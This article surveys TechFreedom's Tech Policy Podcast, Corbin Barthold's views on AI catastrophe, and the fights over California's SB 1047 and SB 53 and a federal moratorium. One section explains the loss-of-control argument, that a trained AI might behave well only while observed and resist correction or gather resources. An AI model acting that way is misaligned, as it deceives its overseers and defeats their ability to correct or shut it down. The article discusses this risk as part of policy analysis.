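# TechFreedom's Tech Policy Podcast and Corbin Barthold's commentary on AI risk

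## The podcast, its host and TechFreedom

The *Tech Policy Podcast* is an American interview programme about technology law and policy. TechFreedom, a think tank in Washington, launched it in 2016, and Corbin Barthold, a lawyer on TechFreedom's staff, hosted it until 2026. AI has been a recurring subject since 2023. On the show and in essays, Barthold has discussed whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, whether governments should impose safety rules on the companies that build it, and whether the free speech protections in the US Constitution's First Amendment cover what AI systems produce. TechFreedom's president, Berin Szóka, has written on some of the same questions. Their opponents in these disputes are safety advocates, the people and groups who want law or policy to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

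### TechFreedom

Szóka, a telecommunications and internet lawyer, founded TechFreedom in 2010 according to Lawfare's *Berin Szóka*, and in 2011 according to *TechFreedom* in InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups. He came from the Progress & Freedom Foundation, another think tank on digital policy, which closed during the financial downturn. In a 2019 interview with the news service InsideSources, he said he had wanted to continue its work and cover issues it had neglected, such as civil liberties and surveillance. According to Tech Policy Press' *Berin Szóka*, he now covers transatlantic internet law from Europe while writing a doctoral thesis on the far right's campaign against content moderation.

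TechFreedom's formal mission, according to Charity Navigator's *Techfreedom*, is to promote technology that "improves the human condition and expands individual capacity to choose". On its website, TechFreedom says it expects the future to be mostly great "if we let it", regards progress as endless trial and error, and wants simple rules that address clear harms and can change over time. It describes itself as nonpartisan, while InfluenceWatch calls it libertarian-leaning. Szóka told InsideSources that TechFreedom was "not an advocacy shop" but a public interest law firm. Much of its output is legal work, such as briefs to courts, comments to regulators, open letters and testimony to Congress. Its small staff includes an AI policy counsel, Andy Jung.

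TechFreedom has a modest budget. Its revenue rose from about $531,000 in 2013 to $1.26 million in 2020, according to tax filings summarised by InfluenceWatch, and ProPublica's *Techfreedom* lists $1.46 million for 2024. TechFreedom spent $1.7 million in 2024 and ended the year with $131,000 in assets, down from $766,000 at the end of 2020.

Some of TechFreedom's known funding comes from the network of the libertarian industrialist Charles Koch. InfluenceWatch names the Charles Koch Institute as a donor in 2019 and notes that Stand Together Trust, which Koch founded, lists TechFreedom among the organisations it supports. TechFreedom has also received money from industry. The National Association of Broadcasters donated in 2019, Google has listed TechFreedom among the groups that receive the most from its US policy team, and Cause IQ, a database on nonprofits, records a $50,000 grant from NCTA,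 the cable industry's trade association. InfluenceWatch also counts Facebook as a supporter. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so they have a direct stake in the laws TechFreedom comments on. However, none of these entries links a gift to work on AI, and most of those with dates are older than that work.

### Corbin Barthold

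Barthold clerked for two federal judges, became a partner in a Los Angeles litigation firm and then handled appeals at the Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm, according to TechFreedom's *Corbin K. Barthold*. At TechFreedom he was Internet Policy Counsel and Director of Appellate Litigation. When it announced his hiring, TechFreedom said he would expand its role in appeals on internet policy, telecoms, antitrust and civil liberties, and help with regulatory comments and opinion pieces.

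Barthold's professional expertise therefore bears most directly on the constitutional argument about AI, while he writes about catastrophe as an essayist. In June 2025 he published "AI and the End of the World", subtitled "Stray thoughts on a bizarre future", and "More Thoughts on AI" in his personal newsletter, *Policy & Palimpsests*. Both essays express his own views. TechFreedom states its official positions in court briefs, regulatory comments and letters, and podcast guests speak for neither Barthold nor TechFreedom.

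TechFreedom was still presenting Barthold as a member of its staff in April 2026, but by July he had joined NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, as a Senior Litigation Fellow. His duties there include litigation to ensure that the First Amendment "fully protects emerging technologies", including AI. Christopher Marchese, the NetChoice executive who welcomed him, had been a guest on the podcast in March 2025. Any arguments Barthold now makes about AI come from an industry association's litigator, which he was not when he made the podcast episodes and wrote the essays.

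### The programme

Ashkhen Kazaryan, now at The Future of Free Speech, hosted TechFreedom's *Tech Policy Podcast* before Barthold and returned as a guest in autumn 2025 for the episode *Algorithms Rule the Internet (and Ash Feels Fine)*. TechFreedom, a think tank, says the show offers conversations with journalists, lawyers and academics. Most episodes are interviews lasting forty minutes to an hour and a quarter, but Barthold also recorded some alone, some with colleagues and some jointly with other podcasts.

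The catalogue of TechFreedom's *Tech Policy Podcast* reached 442 items in 2026, including unnumbered re-runs. The last numbered episode listed is 434, an interview of 14 April 2026 about a book on free speech. A re-run followed on 28 April. It is unclear whether the programme has continued without Barthold.

AI takes up a growing share of the show. Going by TechFreedom's show notes, it was the main subject of only three of the twenty-eight numbered episodes from October 2024 to July 2025. Most of the rest covered antitrust, TikTok, online speech and the Trump administration. From September 2025 to April 2026, AI was the main subject of six out of fifteen, excluding episodes 427 and 428. None of the six was mainly about catastrophe. They covered legal liability, OpenAI's corporate structure, jobs and, in three consecutive episodes, the First Amendment.

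The main AI episodes begin with number 346 in June 2023. Its guest, the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer, summarised the conversation in Technology Liberation Front's *Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023). In 2024, TechFreedom's special edition *AI and Everything* collected excerpts from this and other conversations.

| Episode | Date | Guests | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 346 | June 2023 | Adam Thierer | Who is afraid of AI, and should it start out free of regulation? |
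| 355, 361, 363, 369, 375, 377 | 2023–24 | James Pethokoukis, Brian Frye, Alice Marwick, Ari Cohn, Samuel Hammond, Robert Atkinson, Arnold Kling | What will AI mean for art, elections and the capacity of the state, and which beliefs about technology are wrong? |
| Special: *AI and Everything* | 2024 | Excerpts from ten earlier guests | Is AI a miracle or a threat, and how should people govern it? |
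| 397, 398 | 17 and 24 February 2025 | Andy Jung and Santana Boulton (TechFreedom) | Where are AI innovation and competition heading, and is regulation futile? |
| 413 | 10 July 2025 | Richard Morrison (Competitive Enterprise Institute) | How could AI affect art, culture and politics? |
| 418 | 15 September 2025 | Ari Cohn (FIRE), Tom Kurland (Patterson Belknap) | What should courts do with product-liability suits against social media and AI companies? |
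| 421 | 22 October 2025 | Sri Muppidi (The Information) | Who gains power from OpenAI's corporate overhaul? |
| 429 | 11 February 2026 | Brent Orrell (American Enterprise Institute) | What is the future of work alongside very capable machines? |
| 431 | February or March 2026 | None; Barthold alone | Why should the First Amendment protect algorithms and AI? |
| 432 | 23 March 2026 | Joel Thayer, Ashkhen Kazaryan, Luke Hogg | How should the First Amendment work in a world of algorithms and AI? |
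| 433 | 7 April 2026 | Andy Jung and Santana Boulton (TechFreedom) | Are AI outputs protected expression? |

Episode 414, *Beware the Butlerian Jihad*, from the summer of 2025, belongs with these. Its title refers to the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Episode 413 was a joint production with the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and several other guests work for organisations with similar views. The table lists nobody from a group whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, so listeners will have heard the case for doing so mostly from people who doubt it or who came to discuss something else.

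### Loss of control, and the case for trial and error

Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Safety advocates worry that if progress continues, developers will build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work, including strategy, persuasion and the design of further AI. Developers train these systems by adjusting billions of internal numbers until their behaviour scores well, rather than by writing in goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same scores. A system with the intended goals may look the same in every test as one that has learned to behave well only under observation. Whatever its goal, a system will usually reach it more easily if it stays switched on, keeps the goal unaltered and acquires money, computers or influence. A capable system with the wrong goal would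 therefore have reason to resist correction, even without malice towards people, and if it were the better strategist, people might not get a second chance to correct it. The argument depends on all these steps, and a critic can doubt that such systems will arrive soon or at all, that training leaves their goals so uncertain, or that people would be unable to stop them.

TechFreedom argues from a tradition much older than Washington's worries about AI. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can collect it, and that markets make better use of it. Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* applied similar thinking to technology and social change. Szóka told InsideSources that this book was his "lodestar", and he named Hayek as an influence too. The tradition favours letting people build and sell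 new things without asking permission, and using the law against harms once they are clear. Thierer calls a technology that starts on these terms "born free". The opposite approach is the precautionary principle, that governments should restrict a technology until its developers show that it is safe. Szóka also argues, drawing on Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*, that new firms displace giants by doing something completely different, so regulation that locks in one way of doing things protects the giants.

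The two sides disagree about whether people could recover from mistakes with AI. Trial and error works when people survive the error and can learn from it, as they do with most technologies. Safety advocates reply that nobody would be able to adapt after losing control of a system more capable than its makers. The free-market case therefore applies easily to AI harms such as fraud or bad advice, which courts can identify and remedy, but much less easily to an irreversible harm. How far it applies there depends on how likely that harm is.

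### Opposition to the Trump administration

Opposition to AI regulation also has partisan backing in the United States. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that President Trump demanded a single federal standard for AI in November 2025, in place of fifty state regimes, and issued an executive order to that end a month later. TechFreedom, however, had publicly declared itself an opponent of the White House.

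Barthold signed TechFreedom's *A Statement of Resolve—and a Plea for Support* on 7 April 2025. In it, he called the administration "a clear and present danger to the republic" and accused it of attacking the separation of powers, politicising the justice system and disregarding due process. He also criticised the right for dropping the Constitution once its limits became inconvenient, and the left for spending more effort on "problematizing" the constitutional structure than on preserving it. He wrote that TechFreedom now treated tech policy and the defence of the rule of law as one mission, because the administration used tech regulation to punish its enemies.

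The podcast followed the same course that spring, when Barthold devoted episodes to the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and antitrust agency, and to the transfer of prisoners to El Salvador. Szóka interviewed Anna Gomez of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, at a conference on the constitutional limits of both agencies' power over speech. TechFreedom later organised letters and comments against the FCC's threats to broadcasters, most recently in July 2026 with fifty scholars and organisations.

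Szóka told InsideSources that a congressional hearing in April 2018, at which Republicans complained of censorship by social media companies, had convinced him that the party was "completely lost". According to InfluenceWatch, he stepped down temporarily as TechFreedom's president in March 2020, officially to write a book, days after a tweet suggesting that Trump's death from COVID-19 would be "poetic justice". He deleted the tweet and apologised.

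A settled distrust of official discretion explains TechFreedom's stance on AI better than party loyalty does, though the record cannot exclude some influence from donors. Szóka said in 2019 that he was constantly amazed by people who would give a regulator broad powers without considering how their opponents might abuse them. TechFreedom has applied that concern to the administration's AI policy. According to a list of past work in TechFreedom's *The Future of Federal AI Preemption*, the group argued in early 2026 that the FTC has only limited authority to override state AI laws, and asked the agency to take public comments before completing a policy statement on the subject. Jung wrote in June that displacing those laws would take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. In April, in TechFreedom's *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold, Jung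 and Boulton sided with the AI company Anthropic in its First Amendment lawsuit against Trump's Department of War.

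## Whether AI could end humanity

Barthold took up the question in two essays in June 2025. The first is titled "AI and the End of the World". The subtitle of the second, "It's coming for our minds and our hearts", suggests a different worry, about what AI may do to the way people think and feel.

A few weeks later he returned to these themes on the podcast. The show notes for episode 413, Tech Policy Podcast's *AI: Things Are About to Get Weird*, link both essays and describe a conversation with Richard Morrison about art, culture and politics, with topics including AI "slop" (low-quality machine-made content), an AI civil rights movement and a brief history of panics about technology. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Frontiers with Corbin Barthold*, which covers the same joint episode, lists "doomers" as a topic, along with deepfakes, epistemic bubbles (groups that hear only what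 they already believe) and how to make art in this century.

Catastrophe is one subject among many, and it gets less room than culture and the mind. The headings also suggest impatience with some of the alarm. When Morrison appeared on episode 374 in 2024, TechFreedom listed "Performative tech doomerism" among the topics. The phrase implies that at least some of the fear is a pose, though this may be Morrison's view as much as Barthold's. But Barthold also calls the future "bizarre" and warns that things are about to get weird, so he seems to expect large and strange changes and probably doesn't think AI is mostly hype. Neither the headings nor the show notes give a figure for how likely he thinks extinction is.

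TechFreedom also lists "The Thought Leaders Come for AI" (June 2023) and "Startlingly New" (*City Journal*, March 2024) as related work, but it doesn't name their authors, so they are poor evidence of Barthold's own views. His guests make the more developed arguments on the podcast.

### Adam Thierer on panic

Thierer came on the show in June 2023, after a spring of public warnings about AI. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, had called in an open letter for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, replied that a pause was too weak. He wanted an international ban that governments would enforce, if necessary, with airstrikes on illegal data centres. In Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023), Thierer called this "quite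 insane" and wrote that a "technopanic" over AI was growing faster than any he had covered in 31 years. He also described Yudkowsky as open to using nuclear weapons, whereas Yudkowsky's position was that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

According to Thierer's summary for Technology Liberation Front, he and Barthold discussed why "doom porn" dominates in academic circles. They also talked about a nuclear-style international inspectorate for AI, an "AI Island" to which governments would confine the riskiest research, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of global control and surveillance. Bostrom had argued that if a future invention allowed a few people to destroy civilisation, only something close to universal surveillance might stop them.

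One objection to the idea that AI could end humanity is that people have often panicked about new technologies and have usually been wrong, so they are probably wrong again. This is a fair reason to start out doubtful, but it is not a strong argument on its own. Any society that can look back on its old scares has survived them, whether because the danger was imaginary or because people took precautions. Also, no earlier technology could outthink the people trying to control it.

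The warnings come largely from insiders, unlike those in many earlier panics. Doyle recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023 and later put the odds of extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* uses this point against free-market thinkers. They want government to leave private industry alone because competition makes everyone richer, yet the heads of the leading AI companies keep warning of quite different outcomes. A sceptic could plausibly argue that chief executives talk about AI's dangerous power to advertise their products, but that motive is a poor explanation for warnings from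 people who gave up their jobs.

Thierer also objects that any remedy drastic enough to match the fear would itself be frightening. A worldwide surveillance system would invite tyranny, and bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre could start a war. Safety advocates have to answer this objection when they propose policies, but it doesn't affect how likely the catastrophe is, since a danger can be real even if every known remedy is terrible.

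### What intelligence can and cannot do

The economist Arnold Kling doubts that more intelligence would bring the powers people imagine. In *Wicked Problems Remain*, Kling (2024) borrows the term "wicked problem" for social problems with many tangled causes and no way to test every plausible combination of remedies. Often people cannot agree on what the problem is. His examples include climate change, substance abuse, international relations and economic performance. He thinks some of these will stay wicked however far computer science advances.

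The topics listed for episode 377 of the Tech Policy Podcast, *AI and Wicked Problems*, include central planning and the importance of prices. The argument is an updated version of Friedrich Hayek's, that a faster computer does not help a planner because much of the necessary knowledge does not exist until people face real prices and choose.

Kling's point is a strong argument against the idea that AI could run an economy from the centre. It is a weaker argument against extinction risk, which does not require AI to solve wicked problems. An army can conquer a country without knowing how to govern it well. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns to stop the development of superhuman AI, told the interview podcast Clearer Thinking that the danger is indifference. He said that if systems much smarter than today's did not end up with good aims,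 they would rearrange the world for their own purposes, "and we die as a side effect". Kling's point would refute this only if it applied to overpowering people as well as governing them. There is some case that it does, because war and politics also have tangled causes, and a system that could not predict how people would react might fail in its first attempt. But many human conquerors succeeded despite the same uncertainty.

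Other sceptics doubt that AI will become so capable. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, was responding to Anthropic employees who had said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. His first point was that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examined two forecasts of disaster, the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He traced both to the same three claims: AI improves itself explosively, this produces superintelligence, and the superintelligence has lethal goals. He then checked each claim against evidence from 2023 to 2025. This is a sensible approach, since the argument fails if any one claim is false, but the evidence will soon be out of date.

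Safety advocates reply that human ability is not a natural stopping point for AI. *The Problem*, an essay setting out their case, argues that developers can enlarge an AI system far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain, which has to fit through the birth canal. It predicts that weak systems will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. On this view, the failures of current systems are weak evidence of a ceiling, because uneven ability is expected as systems improve. The reply would be more convincing if it explained how a critic could recognise a ceiling if there were one.

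### Samuel Hammond on institutions

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, is hard to class as a sceptic, because he assumes AI will progress rapidly and asks how that will affect government. The topics of *AI and State Capacity*, episode 369 of the Tech Policy Podcast, include how agencies designed in the 1930s would cope with AI, and "micro-regime changes" such as Uber's. Ride-hailing apps replaced much of what taxi commissions did, including checking drivers and setting fares, before the commissions could respond. Hammond thinks AI could similarly replace much of the work of many other public bodies.

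He later set out the mechanism in an interview with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Courts and regulators can cope with their work partly because filing a lawsuit or a complaint takes time and money. If AI makes filing quick and almost free, they face the equivalent of a denial-of-service attack, in which a system fails because it receives too many requests. Falling transaction costs (the costs of finding people to deal with, agreeing terms and enforcing them) also make private substitutes for public services more attractive. Where the state does keep up, AI may let it enforce existing laws far more completely than their drafters expected. The episode's topics include "Techno-totalitarianism vs. techno-feudalism", the choice between a state that watches everything and one that has lost its functions to private powers.

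Public institutions could collapse without causing extinction, or even killing most people. But such a collapse matters to the free-market case for trial and error, which relies on courts and agencies to notice and correct harms. If Hammond is right, AI weakens those bodies when people most need them. His worries are close enough to those of safety advocates that he also appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption* republished that conversation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

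### The dispute over p(doom)

Many people in AI state a p(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued on episode 385 that precise figures of this kind are incoherent. The topics in Tech Policy Podcast's *AI Snake Oil* include "p(doom): your guess is as good as anyone's". The show notes link to a 2024 essay in which Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan make the argument more fully. They consider three possible grounds for a probability that a government is supposed to act on.

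The first is a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident because millions of comparable drivers have had accidents or avoided them. Human extinction by AI has no comparable past cases, and the possible substitutes give very different answers. Comparing AI with earlier inventions suggests a risk near zero, since none of them wiped out humanity, while comparing it with the arrival of a more intelligent species suggests a much higher one, since humans have driven many animals to extinction.

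A tested theory can make it possible to estimate a risk without past cases. Astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, even if nothing like it has hit before. Nobody has comparable laws for how AI systems acquire goals or how societies respond to AI.

That leaves the judgement of individual forecasters, which deserves trust if they have a good record. Some do, on questions such as elections and wars that resolve within months. But that skill may not carry over to extinction, and small probabilities are very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance that none of them happens is 37 per cent on the first forecaster's estimates and 90 per cent on the second's. Seeing none happen would therefore be only weak evidence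 for the second forecaster, even though their estimates differ tenfold. Extinction is harder still to check because it is a single event, and if it happened nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

Published estimates of the risk vary widely, as one would expect from this argument. Emad Mostaque, the co-founder of Stability AI, puts it at 50 per cent, according to Shapira's *Emad Mostaque Has a 50% P(Doom)*. Hinton's range is 10 to 20 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions) put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but hardly converged. Mostaque's figure is about 130 times the superforecasters', but part of that gap may be due to differences in definition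 and time limit, since "doom" can include outcomes short of extinction.

Kapoor's opponents reply that nobody can avoid having an estimate. They argue that a government that declines to act on a risk because its probability is unknown does exactly what it would do if it thought the probability low. Landau Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, which holds that there is "no firm ground" for predicting how long advanced AI will take, prompted a similar exchange on the forum LessWrong. One commenter, who expects advanced AI later than many do, asked whether this was a rejection of Bayesianism, the view that rational people hold degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives. Otherwise, he suggested, it was "an asymmetric burden of proof", in which only those who predict danger have to prove their case.

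The reply has force because a government might not need to settle whether the experts or the superforecasters are correct. With eight billion people alive, a measure that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would save 24 million lives on average if the experts' median is right, and about three million if the superforecasters' is. Either figure would justify considerable expense. But the one-tenth reduction is at least as uncertain as the estimates of the risk. A badly designed measure could achieve nothing, or make matters worse by driving development to less careful places.

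Kapoor and Narayanan favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. For measures that cause little disruption, this largely answers the charge that they assume a low probability. It does not help with more disruptive ones, such as a long halt to development, which are justified only if the risk is high. Someone has to judge whether it is, and refusing to name a number only hides that judgement. Kapoor's objection to the false precision of the numbers is stronger than a dismissal of the risk would be.

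He also makes a forecast, and events can count against it. The topics for his episode end with "AI danger: sweat the small stuff", and in *Moving the AGI Goal Posts* (Frazier and Kapoor, 2025) he presents AI as a general-purpose technology held back by bottlenecks in adoption. If organisations take years to absorb each advance, people will have time to notice problems and fix them.

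## The case against safety rules for AI models

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to guard against catastrophes before releasing frontier models. TechFreedom opposed the bill, and its staff have repeatedly made two objections since then. They think that the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of supervising how companies build it, and that existing law already covers most of what worries people.

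### SB 1047 and the veto letter

Researchers had been asking for rules like these. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) called for strong oversight, open reporting and effective risk management for the most advanced systems. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" or help someone else cause one. The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks.

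*California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, a Reason article of 13 August 2024 that is hostile to the bill and that TechFreedom counts among its own work, lists further duties. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, hire an outside auditor every year and certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Later that month Wiener removed the criminal penalty. He also softened the central duty, requiring developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent a model from causing critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that it would not.

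After these changes, TechFreedom still opposed the bill. On 27 August it joined seven other groups, including NetChoice and Thierer's employer, the R Street Institute, in asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. In their letter, which appears in R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the groups acknowledged the amendments but objected that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". They argued that developers cannot completely control what customers do with their products, and that the legislature could hold people who misuse AI directly responsible.

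This exaggerates what the bill required. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and a company can meet it even if a determined criminal later misuses its product. A better objection is that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a frontier model. Techdirt's *SB 1047* predicted costly litigation over whether developers had done enough. Courts often judge this by what careful firms in the same industry do, and frontier AI had few settled practices. But any negligence suit after a disaster would involve the same uncertainty, so it is not a reason to prefer lawsuits to safety rules.

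The uncertainty would have affected developers of open models most, because anyone can download and alter those models. SB 1047 covered altered copies, and Reason predicted that companies would keep their models closed to avoid lawsuits. That would be a loss to the universities and small firms that depend on open models. However, a developer cannot recall an open model after discovering it is dangerous, so testing before release matters even more for open models.

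The eight groups also called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties. They quoted research which concluded that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. Even if that conclusion is right, it matters little for weapons, because a model can give a chemist useful instructions without being able to learn by itself. The lack of past cases is also weak evidence about models more capable than those already released. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes a supporter of the bill's whistleblower protections who wanted them to cover more than known risks for this reason.

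Wiener answered the objection about cost by saying that the leading companies had already promised to test their models for these dangers. The groups' complaint about scope was more specific. SB 1047 used average market prices for cloud computing to decide which models it covered, but large customers negotiate their own prices, so a developer might not know whether the law applied to it. This was a good criticism of the drafting, though not of safety rules in general. Unexpectedly for a coalition that included free-market think tanks, the groups also regretted that amendments had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, to a feasibility study.

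### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but his reasons differed from TechFreedom's. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether people were using a system in high-risk settings. He worried about innovation, as the eight groups did, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied that the veto left the companies building this technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

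Newsom had also asked researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to propose guardrails. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) described their draft as a retreat from the "more panicky approaches" of 2023. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 is much narrower, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which a company can check in its own accounts. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a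 model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and employees who raise concerns have legal protection.

As SB 53 moved through the legislature, lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill also sets no standard for how safe a model has to be, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Two signatories of the 2024 letter, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it, while Anthropic and many safety advocates supported it. The committee's summary doesn't list TechFreedom as a supporter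 or an opponent.

### The state-law moratorium

While California was working on SB 53, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing such laws. On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215–214 to pass President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which included a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the R Street Institute expected it to cover at least those laws that set specific standards for AI. Senators suggested a five-year compromise, but it did not win enough support, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

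TechFreedom's staff disliked state AI laws. Barthold, Jung and Boulton discussed them in episodes 397 and 398 in February 2025, and the topics in TechFreedom's *AI Policy Potpourri (Part Two)* include "600 state AI bills (might be 600 too many)". But Barthold's reaction to the moratorium's failure was more mixed than that heading suggests.

Barthold discussed the moratorium on state AI regulation in July 2025 as a guest on *So to Speak*, the podcast of the free speech group FIRE. TechFreedom carried the conversation as episode 414, *Beware the Butlerian Jihad*. According to the transcript in FIRE's *Tech check*, he thought the moratorium was badly drafted and called its ten-year term "kind of insane", given how fast AI was moving. He would have accepted a shorter period and a more careful definition of what it covered. Still, he considered it "directionally correct" to keep states from regulating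 AI outputs and model training.

Barthold worried mainly about political control over what models tell people. He expected left-wing states to demand that developers correct their models for bias, and right-wing states to respond with "equally stupid" rules. He described audits of model development as a way for the "professional managerial class" to take control, and recalled that Anthropic's Claude once called a question about the Western canon problematic. His fear is reasonable for audits of political or demographic bias, since people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. It is much less reasonable for audits of whether a model can help someone make nerve gas, and Barthold did not distinguish between the two kinds of audit.

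Barthold also questioned an argument from his own side. Thierer had called the Senate vote a devastating blow to small AI companies, which he said could not afford to comply with so many different laws. Barthold thought the point was valid but saw "a certain strategic pivot" towards it as opponents of regulation realised how deeply many Republicans disliked big technology companies.

Barthold brought up the Butlerian Jihad, the war on thinking machines in *Dune*, while discussing a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the First Amendment protects decisions that a company leaves to AI. He thought the opinion reflected a feeling that algorithms are frightening and therefore need special rules. Using the phrase as the episode's title seems to extend that criticism to other attempts to restrict AI. The comparison fits a law like SB 53 poorly, since the law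 requires companies to publish safety plans rather than destroy machines.

Supporters of the moratorium were still trying to pass it in November 2025, when House Republicans were considering attaching it to the annual defence bill, as Alvarez (2025) reported in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. In January 2026 dozens of groups signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which asked Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws. NetChoice, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Thierer signed, but TechFreedom did not. The letter praised Trump's "foresight", which TechFreedom would have found hard to endorse.

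### Regulating outcomes

Barthold returned to the failed moratorium in episode 415, a webinar with his former employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, and guest Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). TechFreedom's *The State of AI Regulation* lists topics including "The AI panic" and "Regulate outcomes, not models?". a16z favours regulating harmful uses of AI rather than its development. It also invests heavily in AI companies, which would bear the cost of rules on development. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists a16z among that bill's opponents. The firm's financial interest is a reason to check how its idea would handle harms too large for those companies to pay for, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

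Under an outcomes rule, the law applies only when someone uses a model to cause an unlawful harm, regardless of how the company trained it. Legislators would not have to guess which models will be dangerous, and developers of harmless ones would face no extra costs. The rule would also meet Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because it would apply to small models as well as large ones. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* similarly argues for regulating applications, and supports a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography.

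An outcomes rule works well for harms such as fraud, where the threat of lawsuits encourages developers to be careful. A model that helps someone build a weapon is a harder case. Suppose a man with some training in biology uses a model to complete the steps he could not manage alone, then releases a pathogen that kills ten thousand people. Murder is already illegal, but he may be dead or may never have cared about punishment. The victims' families could sue the developer, but they would have to prove that it was careless and that its model made a difference. The developer would argue that the killer's own choice caused the deaths and that he could have found the information elsewhere.

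Even if the families were certain to win, the threat of a lawsuit might not make the developer careful enough, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose releasing a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer is worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer's expected loss is at most $10 million. The developer would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on safeguards that removed the risk, even though they would prevent $100 million of expected damage to society. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, if any insurer would cover such a loss.

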